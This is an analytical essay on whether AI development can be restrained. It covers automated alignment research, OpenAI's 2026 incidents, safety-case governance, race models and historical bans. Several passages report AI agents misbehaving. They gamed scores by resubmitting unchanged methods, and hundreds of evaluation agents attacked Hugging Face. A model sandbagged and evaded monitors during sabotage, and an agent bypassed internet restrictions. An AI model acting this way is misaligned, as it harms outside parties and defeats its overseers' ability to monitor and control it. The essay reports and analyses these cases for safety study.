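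The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so agents could be useful even if they did worse than people in a fair comparison.

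These methods reduced the faults but did not eliminate them. In side experiments on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The small models were also far weaker than the agents working on them, whereas the fear is about systems stronger than whoever is trying to align them. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had already had some alignment training. After about 60 hours of this work, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full process. This is impressive, but the two models scored 156 and 158 on a common index of capability, so the result is little evidence about whether a model could align one far more capable than itself.

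The experiment's biggest omission is faults that nobody has discovered, because the agents could only improve what somebody already knew how to measure. A fault that appears only when a model works alone for days would take much longer to study than the experiment's 30 minutes per attempt. The team did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers are most dangerous on questions where people cannot reliably judge the answer. Whether a very capable model is sincere is one such question. The experiment therefore shows good progress on methods for fixing known faults, but much less on producing evidence that a new model is safe.

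Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The team reported no results from these attempts. The figure excludes any cheating the monitors missed, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Barrett and colleagues think the plan to let AI solve AI safety is doubtful unless the people who decide about the next model end up understanding the work. Chen's team took a step in that direction by making each agent write a short paper explaining its method before seeing the result. But the team still got far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them.

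### What OpenAI's models showed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated when they should have been isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. This resembles the boat race, except that the agents harmed an outside company in pursuit of a better score.

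The incident gives some support to the gradual-learning reply. The harm was limited, people found out about it, and OpenAI changed its practices. It concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) alone to contain its models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the most advanced models will train without a live internet connection, while teams of strong models keep trying to break out so that engineers can find the weaknesses first. The company also paused some training and extended its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity with every fragment of text it produces, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. This monitoring increases the computing power needed to run the models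 by an estimated 20%.

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If OpenAI needed a week to connect hundreds of attacking agents to its own evaluation, it could easily miss something more subtle.

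Better monitoring was the obvious remedy, but one of the main ways to monitor a model was already becoming less reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September, reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes there, and less likely to write anything incriminating. In tests it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI points out that the model was told to evade monitoring in most of these tests. The results therefore show what Astra can do, which may be very different from what it tends to do.

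Gizmodo reports that Astra's safety documentation describes "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. The year before, OpenAI researchers including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had co-written a paper that called this kind of monitoring "fragile". The decrease may be partly due to a new process, described by Fortune (2026), in which some of Astra's reasoning is not in ordinary language. Pachocki and several colleagues objected that the press had caused undue alarm, and said OpenAI had limited its use of the technique.

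OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehavior. Some of that drop could be because the monitors missed more, but probably not all of it, because OpenAI's monitors examine what a model does as well as what it writes. Still, alignment training may be getting better while becoming harder to check, so developers could make progress on a safety method without getting better evidence that it works.

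Astra had improved at staying within its authorized scope, which means doing only what it has permission to do, and OpenAI had praised it for this. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI has since confirmed that it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The tests caught the problem, and OpenAI deserves credit for acting on them. But the improvement had not reliably carried over to the next model, even though the two share a name. A larger jump in capability would presumably make such improvements harder to carry over.

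OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses, and it acknowledges that during research "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Layers help most when they fail independently. If three layers each fail independently once in 100 times, all three fail together once in a million times. But a model that was good at both hacking and concealment would weaken containment and monitoring together. The chance of a joint failure could then be much higher, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

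### Safety cases and who would judge them

In some dangerous industries, an operator must argue that a system is safe before using it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Requiring one for AI would put the burden of proof on the developer, who could not deploy a new model until they had shown that it was safe enough.

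OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but the company calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. Until it can, training could presumably continue on weaker arguments. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. OpenAI has since said that a model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

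OpenAI's own staff would mostly judge whether a training run is safe. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article in the Chinese financial press, a colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Individual vetoes protect better than a majority vote would because one worried person can stop the run, but everyone who holds a veto works for the company that wants to train the model.

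The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board would also see the safety cases. When OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee in 2024, its chair was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, and its members included a retired general. In its November account of its procedures, OpenAI says that the committee may oversee safety decisions, but does not say that it must approve them.

Some outsiders now have access too. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations that study AI models. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Together these claims nearly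 make up a small safety case. The last claim, about detection, will be the hardest to support if later models continue the trend seen in Astra.

These arrangements give assessors less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he said it would match what employees have. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the projects are short, that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. These researchers are hardly neutral, but some of the limits are clear from the terms. Transluce, for example, may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

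A government agency could judge safety cases more independently, provided it could compel companies to cooperate. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote for OpenAI that the company wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written with Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, beginning with reliable monitoring, before building more powerful systems. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The value of this conditional commitment depends on who decides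 whether building superintelligence would mean giving up that control.

The proposal doesn't settle that. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of the plan, notes that the proposal leaves open both enforcement and the role of governments. The proposed yardstick, perplexity, is also a problem. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains that models make by reasoning in steps. OpenAI has published its own figures, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code. A regulator might therefore have to trust a developer's numbers to know when a safety case was due.

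Independent judges would also need to understand the safety case. Barrett and colleagues would require the decision-maker to explain it, predict how the system would behave in changed conditions, look for flaws in the argument and revise it when new evidence arrives. A head of government would normally leave much of this to experts, but nobody has expertise in a kind of system that does not exist yet. Altman and Brockman warn that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. The people judging its safety case would have the same trouble understanding such a system. If the developer really bore the burden of proof, the judges would have to refuse permission whenever they could not follow the argument.

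## Whether competitors would hold back

A regulator can stop only the developers it has power over from training a model, and their competitors elsewhere can carry on. The most common objection to restraint is that whoever stops hands the lead to a rival, who builds the dangerous system anyway. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is one form of this objection. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also raised it against the Statement on Superintelligence. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the institute pointed to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

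A similar worry applies to companies. Grace summarizes the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that criticism of AI developers mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful ones, so the reckless ones build dangerous AI first. If that is right, voluntary restraint leaves the remaining developers less careful on average.

Both versions assume that a developer does better by building, whatever its rivals do. That is true only under some conditions, and a simple game shows which ones.

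### Grace's two-player game

Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes all 10 of the other's units, but if both build, neither takes anything. If anyone builds, there is also a probability p of doom, in which case both players lose 10 units and neither takes anything. The table shows the average result for the player in the first column.

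| This player | The other player | No risk (p = 0) | Even odds (p = 0.5) | Certain doom (p = 1) | Any p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Holds back | 9 | −1 | −11 | 9 − 20p |
| Holds back | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Builds | Builds | −1 | −6 | −11 | −1 − 10p |

If building AI carries no risk of doom, this is an ordinary arms race. Each player does better by building, whether the other holds back (9 instead of 0) or builds (−1 instead of −10). Both therefore build, and both end up worse off than if neither had. If building makes doom certain, which Grace calls the suicide race, each player does better by holding back, whether or not the other builds.

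At even odds, each player does best by copying the other. Building alone gives −1, compared with 0 if both hold back, and holding back alone gives −10, compared with −6 if both build. Two players who trust each other can therefore both hold back, since neither gains by cheating.

Grace's rules imply two values of p at which the game changes from one kind to another, though she does not calculate them. Against a rival who holds back, building is better if 9 − 20p is more than 0, so p must be below 0.45. Against a rival who builds, building is better if −1 − 10p is more than −10, so p must be below 0.9. Building is therefore better whatever the rival does when p is below 0.45, and holding back is better whatever the rival does when p is above 0.9. Between those values, each side does best to match the other.

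In that middle range, a player has to guess what the rival will do. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back then gives −10(1 − q) on average, while building gives q(9 − 20p) + (1 − q)(−1 − 10p). Holding back is better if

q > (9 − 10p) / (10p)

At a danger level of p = 0.5, a player should hold back only if the rival is more than 80% likely to do so. At p = 0.7, a 29% chance is enough. The greater the danger, the less a player needs to trust the rival, and anything that raises trust, such as reliable inspection, makes it reasonable to hold back at lower levels of danger.

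### What drives the numbers

These thresholds are no guide to the real risk at which countries should stop, because Grace made up the payoffs. The least realistic one is a loss of 10 units for extinction, the same as for losing to a rival. Most people would much rather live in a world that China or an American company dominates than die along with everyone else.

Suppose instead that extinction has a payoff of −100. Building against a rival who holds back is then worthwhile only if p is below 9/110, or about 8%. Holding back also requires less trust, because the probability that the rival holds back only has to exceed (9 − 10p) / (100p). At a 15% risk of doom, a player in the original game should always build, but here a player should hold back if the rival is more likely than not to do so.

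The upper threshold stays at 90% no matter how bad extinction is, because doom in the game is equally likely with one builder or two. A player who abstains while the rival builds is just as likely to die, and so gains nothing by abstaining. Whether holding back alone is worthwhile therefore depends on whether a second builder makes doom more or less likely, which is not part of the game.

Another competitor might make extinction more likely, because each side in a close race has a reason to skimp on safety. Suppose a lone builder has a 30% chance of causing extinction, which still counts as a loss of 100. If a second builder raises that risk by more than six percentage points, a player does better to hold back even if it knows its rival will go ahead.

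But a careful second builder might also lower the risk by winning a race that a careless one would otherwise have won. This is the best argument for companies like Anthropic, but it works only if care makes the winner's system enough safer. Grace points out that it is futile for a safety-minded team to win if it doesn't know how to make its system safe enough for people to survive. If alignment is as far off as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, it matters little which team wins.

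Grace also built a more detailed model that includes the careless rival. The two sides race to build powerful AI, and each divides its effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, the rival puts all its effort into capabilities and is more likely to misuse powerful AI if it succeeds, while an unaligned system has only a 7% chance of causing doom. If the careful side puts all its effort into safety, its chance of winning drops from 50% to zero, but half the value of its safety work carries over to the rival.

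In Grace's model of this situation, the careful side does best by putting everything into safety, though most people would probably say it should race. Making the likely winner half safe is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe system. Grace warns that her models probably aren't very good. The result also depends heavily on how much safety work carries over to the rival, which can read published research for free but may not want to spend time and computing power applying it.

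### Racing when one side is ahead

In Grace's simple game the players are equally strong. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models developers who may differ in capability and who choose how much safety to give up. Safety slows a developer down, so each is tempted to cut it to win. Roussel and colleagues credit this model as the first to formalize the race to the bottom in AI development.

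"Racing to the Precipice" finds that knowing too much about a rival's progress can be dangerous, because a team that sees it is slightly behind knows that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. The temptation to cut safety also grows with the number of competitors and the advantage of winning. But in the model, the harm from a catastrophe never exceeds the benefit of winning, so the model leaves out the main reason to hold back.

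Roussel and colleagues changed that in a preprint published in May 2026. Their players are two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. Four quantities determine what they do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead. It is zero if the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where a loser that stays safe does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
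- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is relative to the value of winning safely. If C is 2, the catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is high when nobody can be sure whether superintelligence is possible or who would build it first.

A state that pauses runs no risk of causing a catastrophe, while one that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when they are level and rises with its lead, Δ. A state is more likely to win if it races while its rival pauses.

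A moratorium is stable if neither state would gain by racing while the other pauses. The laggard is the harder one to satisfy, since it has more to gain from a sprint. With s standing for the 85% chance that a racing winner stays in control, the laggard keeps to the moratorium if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] × P − 1

The model has four possible outcomes, and the formulas in the preprint's appendix show when each occurs. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1), both race if C is below about 1.6, an outcome the preprint calls Preemption. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome is Trust, in which each state would pause if it expected the other to. Above about 8.9, the outcome is Safe Harmony, in which each state pauses whatever it expects the other to do.

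The fourth outcome, Subversion, requires one state to be well ahead. If the leader would win nine times out of ten on equal terms, it pauses once C reaches about 1, even if the laggard races. The laggard doesn't pause until C is about 3.7. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it, which is what American opponents of a pause fear from China. A large lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing.

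A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes a moratorium easier. For level states, cutting the prize W to 0.7 or doubling the uncertainty σ to 0.2 lowers the threshold for a stable moratorium from 1.6 to about 0.8. Governments could reduce the prize, for example, by agreeing in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence, which would give them less reason to fear losing.

The result also depends on the assumed 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of extinction are closer to 5%, but they wanted to include other disasters, such as permanent loss of control, which survey respondents consider more likely. With a 5% risk, the threshold for level states rises from 1.6 to about 2.9, but anyone who thinks extinction is several times worse than winning is good should still prefer a mutual pause.

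The model makes a pause look more attractive than a ban would be, because if both states pause, one of them still wins safely. "Pause" here means careful development that always succeeds. If safety methods never become ready, a moratorium gives neither state the prize, and the temptation to race could be stronger than in the model.

### What the models leave out

In these models, the race objection can fail even when every player is selfish. It may still hold today, because real competitors differ from the modeled players in important ways.

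The models assume that the players agree about the danger. If one developer in Grace's game puts the chance of doom at 70% and its rival puts it at 10%, the rival will always build. The worried developer knows this, and since 70% is below the upper threshold, it should build too. The more optimistic player therefore decides what both do, even if it is wrong. Grace suggests talking to the rival, which has no real interest in a machine that would kill it. She also observes that if only fear of China keeps the United States from acting, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

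Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the danger. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 international summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. These are much better evidence for public concern than for official policy. President Trump, who wants to encourage superintelligence, revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two of the preprint's seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

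States are also made up of competing groups. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American parties compete for office every four years, which favours short-term decisions. A president might gain more from an AI boom before the next election than from preventing a disaster after it.

Companies have even weaker reasons to stop than states do. A successful developer's shareholders keep much of the profit, while everybody bears the risk of extinction. In Grace's game, a company that counts extinction as a loss of 10, roughly its own stake, would build alone at any risk below 45%. A government that also counted its citizens' lives, and so put the loss at 100, would want the company to stop once the risk reached about 8%. At any risk between those figures, the company wants to build and the public should want it stopped, even if they agree on every fact. Liability doesn't solve this problem,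 because nobody could sue after extinction.

People often make the same choice without a treaty and without being in a prisoner's dilemma. Grace points out that the world eats almost no sand because almost nobody wants to. If developers came to see superintelligence as certain death, they wouldn't need to trust one another before holding back. If they were less sure, stigma, professional norms and similar laws in different countries could still restrain many of them.

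### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy incorporates the race objection. Under it, Anthropic resembles the frontrunner in Roussel's model, which can stop when it is far ahead but not when the race is close. Competitors are also most tempted to cut corners on safety when the race is close.

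By June, Anthropic had made a different pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same. The newsletter Tech Trenches called this a pledge "that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse. That is too harsh, because in the middle range of Grace's game a reasonable player should offer to match its rivals, provided they believe the offer. But the offer has no effect until somebody finds a way to get them all to agree.

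OpenAI has paused some of its training on its own. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then paused all other tool-use training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

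These pauses show that a leading company can stop without waiting for its rivals, but they were a fairly easy test. OpenAI's own models had misbehaved, and further attacks would have exposed it to lawsuits and political trouble, so it had a selfish reason to repair them. The pauses also barely slowed it down. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after lifting the August hold, and thezvi noted in *AI #196* that it had also released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November.

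Anthropic's latest delay is a better test, because no incident forced it. In September Amodei had committed the company to only one step on its own, admitting outside evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this let others watch what Anthropic did but didn't slow it down. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. It wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then, and that it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

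Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so a six-week delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead. That loss matters, but most of the lead would remain. How much a developer gives up by holding back depends on how long it stops and how far ahead it was.

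Tech Trenches doubts that the delay hurt Anthropic much. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares. However, Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and warned investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably genuine. The embedded evaluators could in principle confirm the dates.

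Meanwhile, competitors went on releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four from Google between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last of these ranks first on an index of coding agents. A Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google must have trained the four models before Amodei announced the delay, so their release doesn't prove that restraint is pointless. It would be stronger evidence if a rival postponed its next training run, or sped it up to take advantage of the gap.

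Amodei thinks a company can improve its rivals' behavior by setting an example, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. OpenAI has promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. But hosting evaluators hurts a company much less than falling behind does, so the promise is weak evidence that rivals would match a long delay. Anthropic's example has more force if it stays in the lead, but Amodei concedes that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. According to thezvi, this makes the strategy a bad trade, because Anthropic pushes others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions.

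Competition law makes it hard for the companies to agree among themselves to slow down. Infobae says they would need an antitrust exemption from the American government even to discuss it. A law that binds every American developer would avoid this problem, and a company that races only because its rivals do should welcome one. In a Common Dreams article (2026), Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI judges Anthropic by whether it supports such a law. The only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says that passing stronger legislation will be one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose it in practice, and suggests that somebody write the bill Amodei's essay describes and ask the company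 to say publicly whether it supports that bill.

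## Technologies that societies have declined to build

A common objection to restraint is that even if today's leading developers held back, somebody would eventually build superintelligence, because people always build what they can. Kurzweil made roughly this argument against Joy in 2000. If he was right, restraint can change only who builds superintelligence and when.

Scientists and governments have given up technologies they could have built, including some valuable ones. Their reasons determine how much this history should encourage anyone who wants to stop superintelligence.

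### The claim that whatever can be built will be

The most careful version is the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He conjectures that people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless research and development "effectively cease". He reasons that progress elsewhere keeps making a neglected technology easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough.

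This is weaker than it sounds. The conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular machines, it sets no date, and it doesn't imply that people will use what they are able to make. A capability that arrives fifty years late still arrives, so the conjecture is no objection to a pause. Nor does it count against a ban that ends once scientists agree on safety, because a safe superintelligence would provide the same capability as an unsafe one. It conflicts only with a ban that lasts forever while other research continues. Bostrom himself names this as one way the conjecture could be false: people might be able to develop something important and never do it. (It would also be false if some possible technology were too difficult for any amount of effort.)

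Bostrom's shorter essay of the same title suggests why permanent restraint has been rare. In the past, if one country chose policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. A world order with a single decision-maker at the top would have no such competitors. Inevitability therefore depends partly on how people govern the world and partly on what technology makes possible.

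Grace thinks economic pressure is limited and often weak, and that the world pursues very few of the technologies open to it. Nobody builds machines to spread caviar on roads, for example, because they would be useless. She argues that an AI system that would probably destroy its makers is just as useless to them, so they would build it only by mistake. Mistakes are a large exception, because few people who fear superintelligence expect anyone to destroy the world on purpose.

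Her example of a technology that people badly needed is penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop it as a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This shows that a great need doesn't automatically attract effort, but it isn't an example of restraint, because nobody was trying to stop penicillin. It also differs from AI, which companies began seriously developing long ago. Strep A vaccines are a better example of restraint. American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

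Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help to bring it about. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes two historians, Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who point out that this belief has consequences when influential people hold it. For example, a developer who is certain that a rival will build superintelligence has little reason to hold back.

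### A pause by biologists

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some worried that a common gut bacterium might carry genes from a cancer virus as a result. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to put off the riskiest experiments. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. A few experiments remained off limits.

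Recombinant DNA was a very valuable technique, but profits from it were still years away. American regulators did not approve the first drug made with it, human insulin, until 1982. The scientists who had to agree were a small community that depended largely on public grants. A biologist could have broken the moratorium in secret, but would have gained little from a result they could not publish.

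The moratorium lasted about seven months and ended as planned, partly thanks to a technical safety method, the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Asilomar is a good precedent for a short pause with a research plan but a poor one for a ban, because the biologists always meant to resume their experiments.

### Biological and nuclear weapons

President Nixon set the precedent that impressed Joy when he ended the American program for offensive biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own program, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials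 blamed infected meat, and Russia did not admit the program until 1992.

The United States had not given up much, since it had nuclear weapons to deter attack and germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. Soviet leaders evidently valued biological weapons more. The convention has no inspectors, and a factory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Other countries could therefore suspect a breach but not easily prove it, and a country that complied got little credit for doing so. Ken Alibek, a former senior official at Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped.

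Restraint has worked better with nuclear weapons, even though many governments wanted them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them during the 1970s, but only nine have them today. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs that states pursued or considered, most of which they abandoned.

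Dozens of governments refrained from building nuclear weapons. Some had a powerful ally to protect them, and most joined a treaty that gave them access to civilian nuclear technology. It also helped that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which usually takes large plants to produce. Inspectors have missed some of these plants, but they are much harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory.

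Nuclear nonproliferation is the most encouraging of the five cases, because countries wanted the weapons and restraint has still mostly held for half a century. But the treaty limited the spread of a weapon that already existed, and it let five countries keep theirs. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, an agreement would have to stop everyone from building it.

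### Cloned and edited babies

Dolly the sheep, whose birth scientists announced in 1997, made human cloning seem possible. Many countries banned it, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. Grace finds it notable that countries mostly avoid human genetic engineering more broadly without any explicit agreement, although she thinks the technology would make them more competitive.

He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, broke the norm. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but the public learned of them only after the birth. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and no rush of imitators followed.

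The norm against human cloning and heritable gene editing survived, but it has not faced much pressure. Few people want to clone themselves, and parents who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually have doctors screen their embryos instead. A single violation also did limited harm. He Jiankui's experiment put a few children at risk, whereas the fear about superintelligence is that humanity would not recover from the first breach.

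### Mirror-image bacteria

Mirror life is the closest parallel to superintelligence, because it does not exist yet and a single release might be irreversible. Many biological molecules have two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each of these molecules. Immune systems recognize molecules by their shape, so people, animals and plants might have little defense against it. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not affect it.

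The warning appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. There were 38 scientists behind it, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. Several of them had seen making a mirror organism as a long-term goal until their own analysis convinced them it was dangerous, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They thought such an organism was at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), which the think tank RAND published in November, gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

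That may be optimistic. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota made a synthetic cell, called SpudCell, out of nonliving chemicals. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. SpudCell shows that biologists are getting better at assembling cells from parts, though it is not mirror life. Amodei argued in January that a sufficiently powerful AI model could make mirror life possible considerably sooner.

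Institutions have responded quickly. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks of mirror organisms "extraordinarily high", and UNESCO's bioethics committee has asked for a global moratorium. In July the United States Government (2026) adopted a policy on life sciences research that "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". Clemson University notes that the policy's definition of dangerous research explicitly includes creating mirror organisms. The policy plainly accepts the principle of restraint, but it works mainly through funding. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the policy bars federal funding for such research and that violators can lose their eligibility for up to five years. Universities that take federal money must also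 monitor some of their other research, but a privately funded laboratory could escape the rules, and there is no binding global ban.

The biologist John Glass has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea, but Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing it is proving difficult. One difficulty is deciding where to stop, because the techniques used to make useful mirror-image molecules could also lead toward a mirror bacterium. These molecules are useful because the body breaks them down slowly, and dialysis patients already take a drug made almost entirely from right-handed amino acids. Scientists disagree about how early to draw the line, and RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* finds no established way to decide which work to restrict. Drawing the line too early can also do harm. The American policy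 covers much more than mirror organisms, and Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) describes fears that it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

Some scientists may also go ahead regardless. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of another RAND report, suggests that they might reject the warnings, trust their own containment or hope for a weapon they can control. It adds that there are few reliable early signs, so prevention has to start before anyone succeeds. Scientists have held back so far, but none of them could yet have built a mirror bacterium. The case shows that scientists can agree early to give something up, and it will be much stronger evidence if they still hold back once they can build one.

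| Technology | How valuable? | Who had to agree? | Could others see a breach? | Did restraint last? | Where AI differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Very, but profits were years away | A small community of biologists | Probably, if anyone published | Seven months, as planned | Companies already earn a lot from it |
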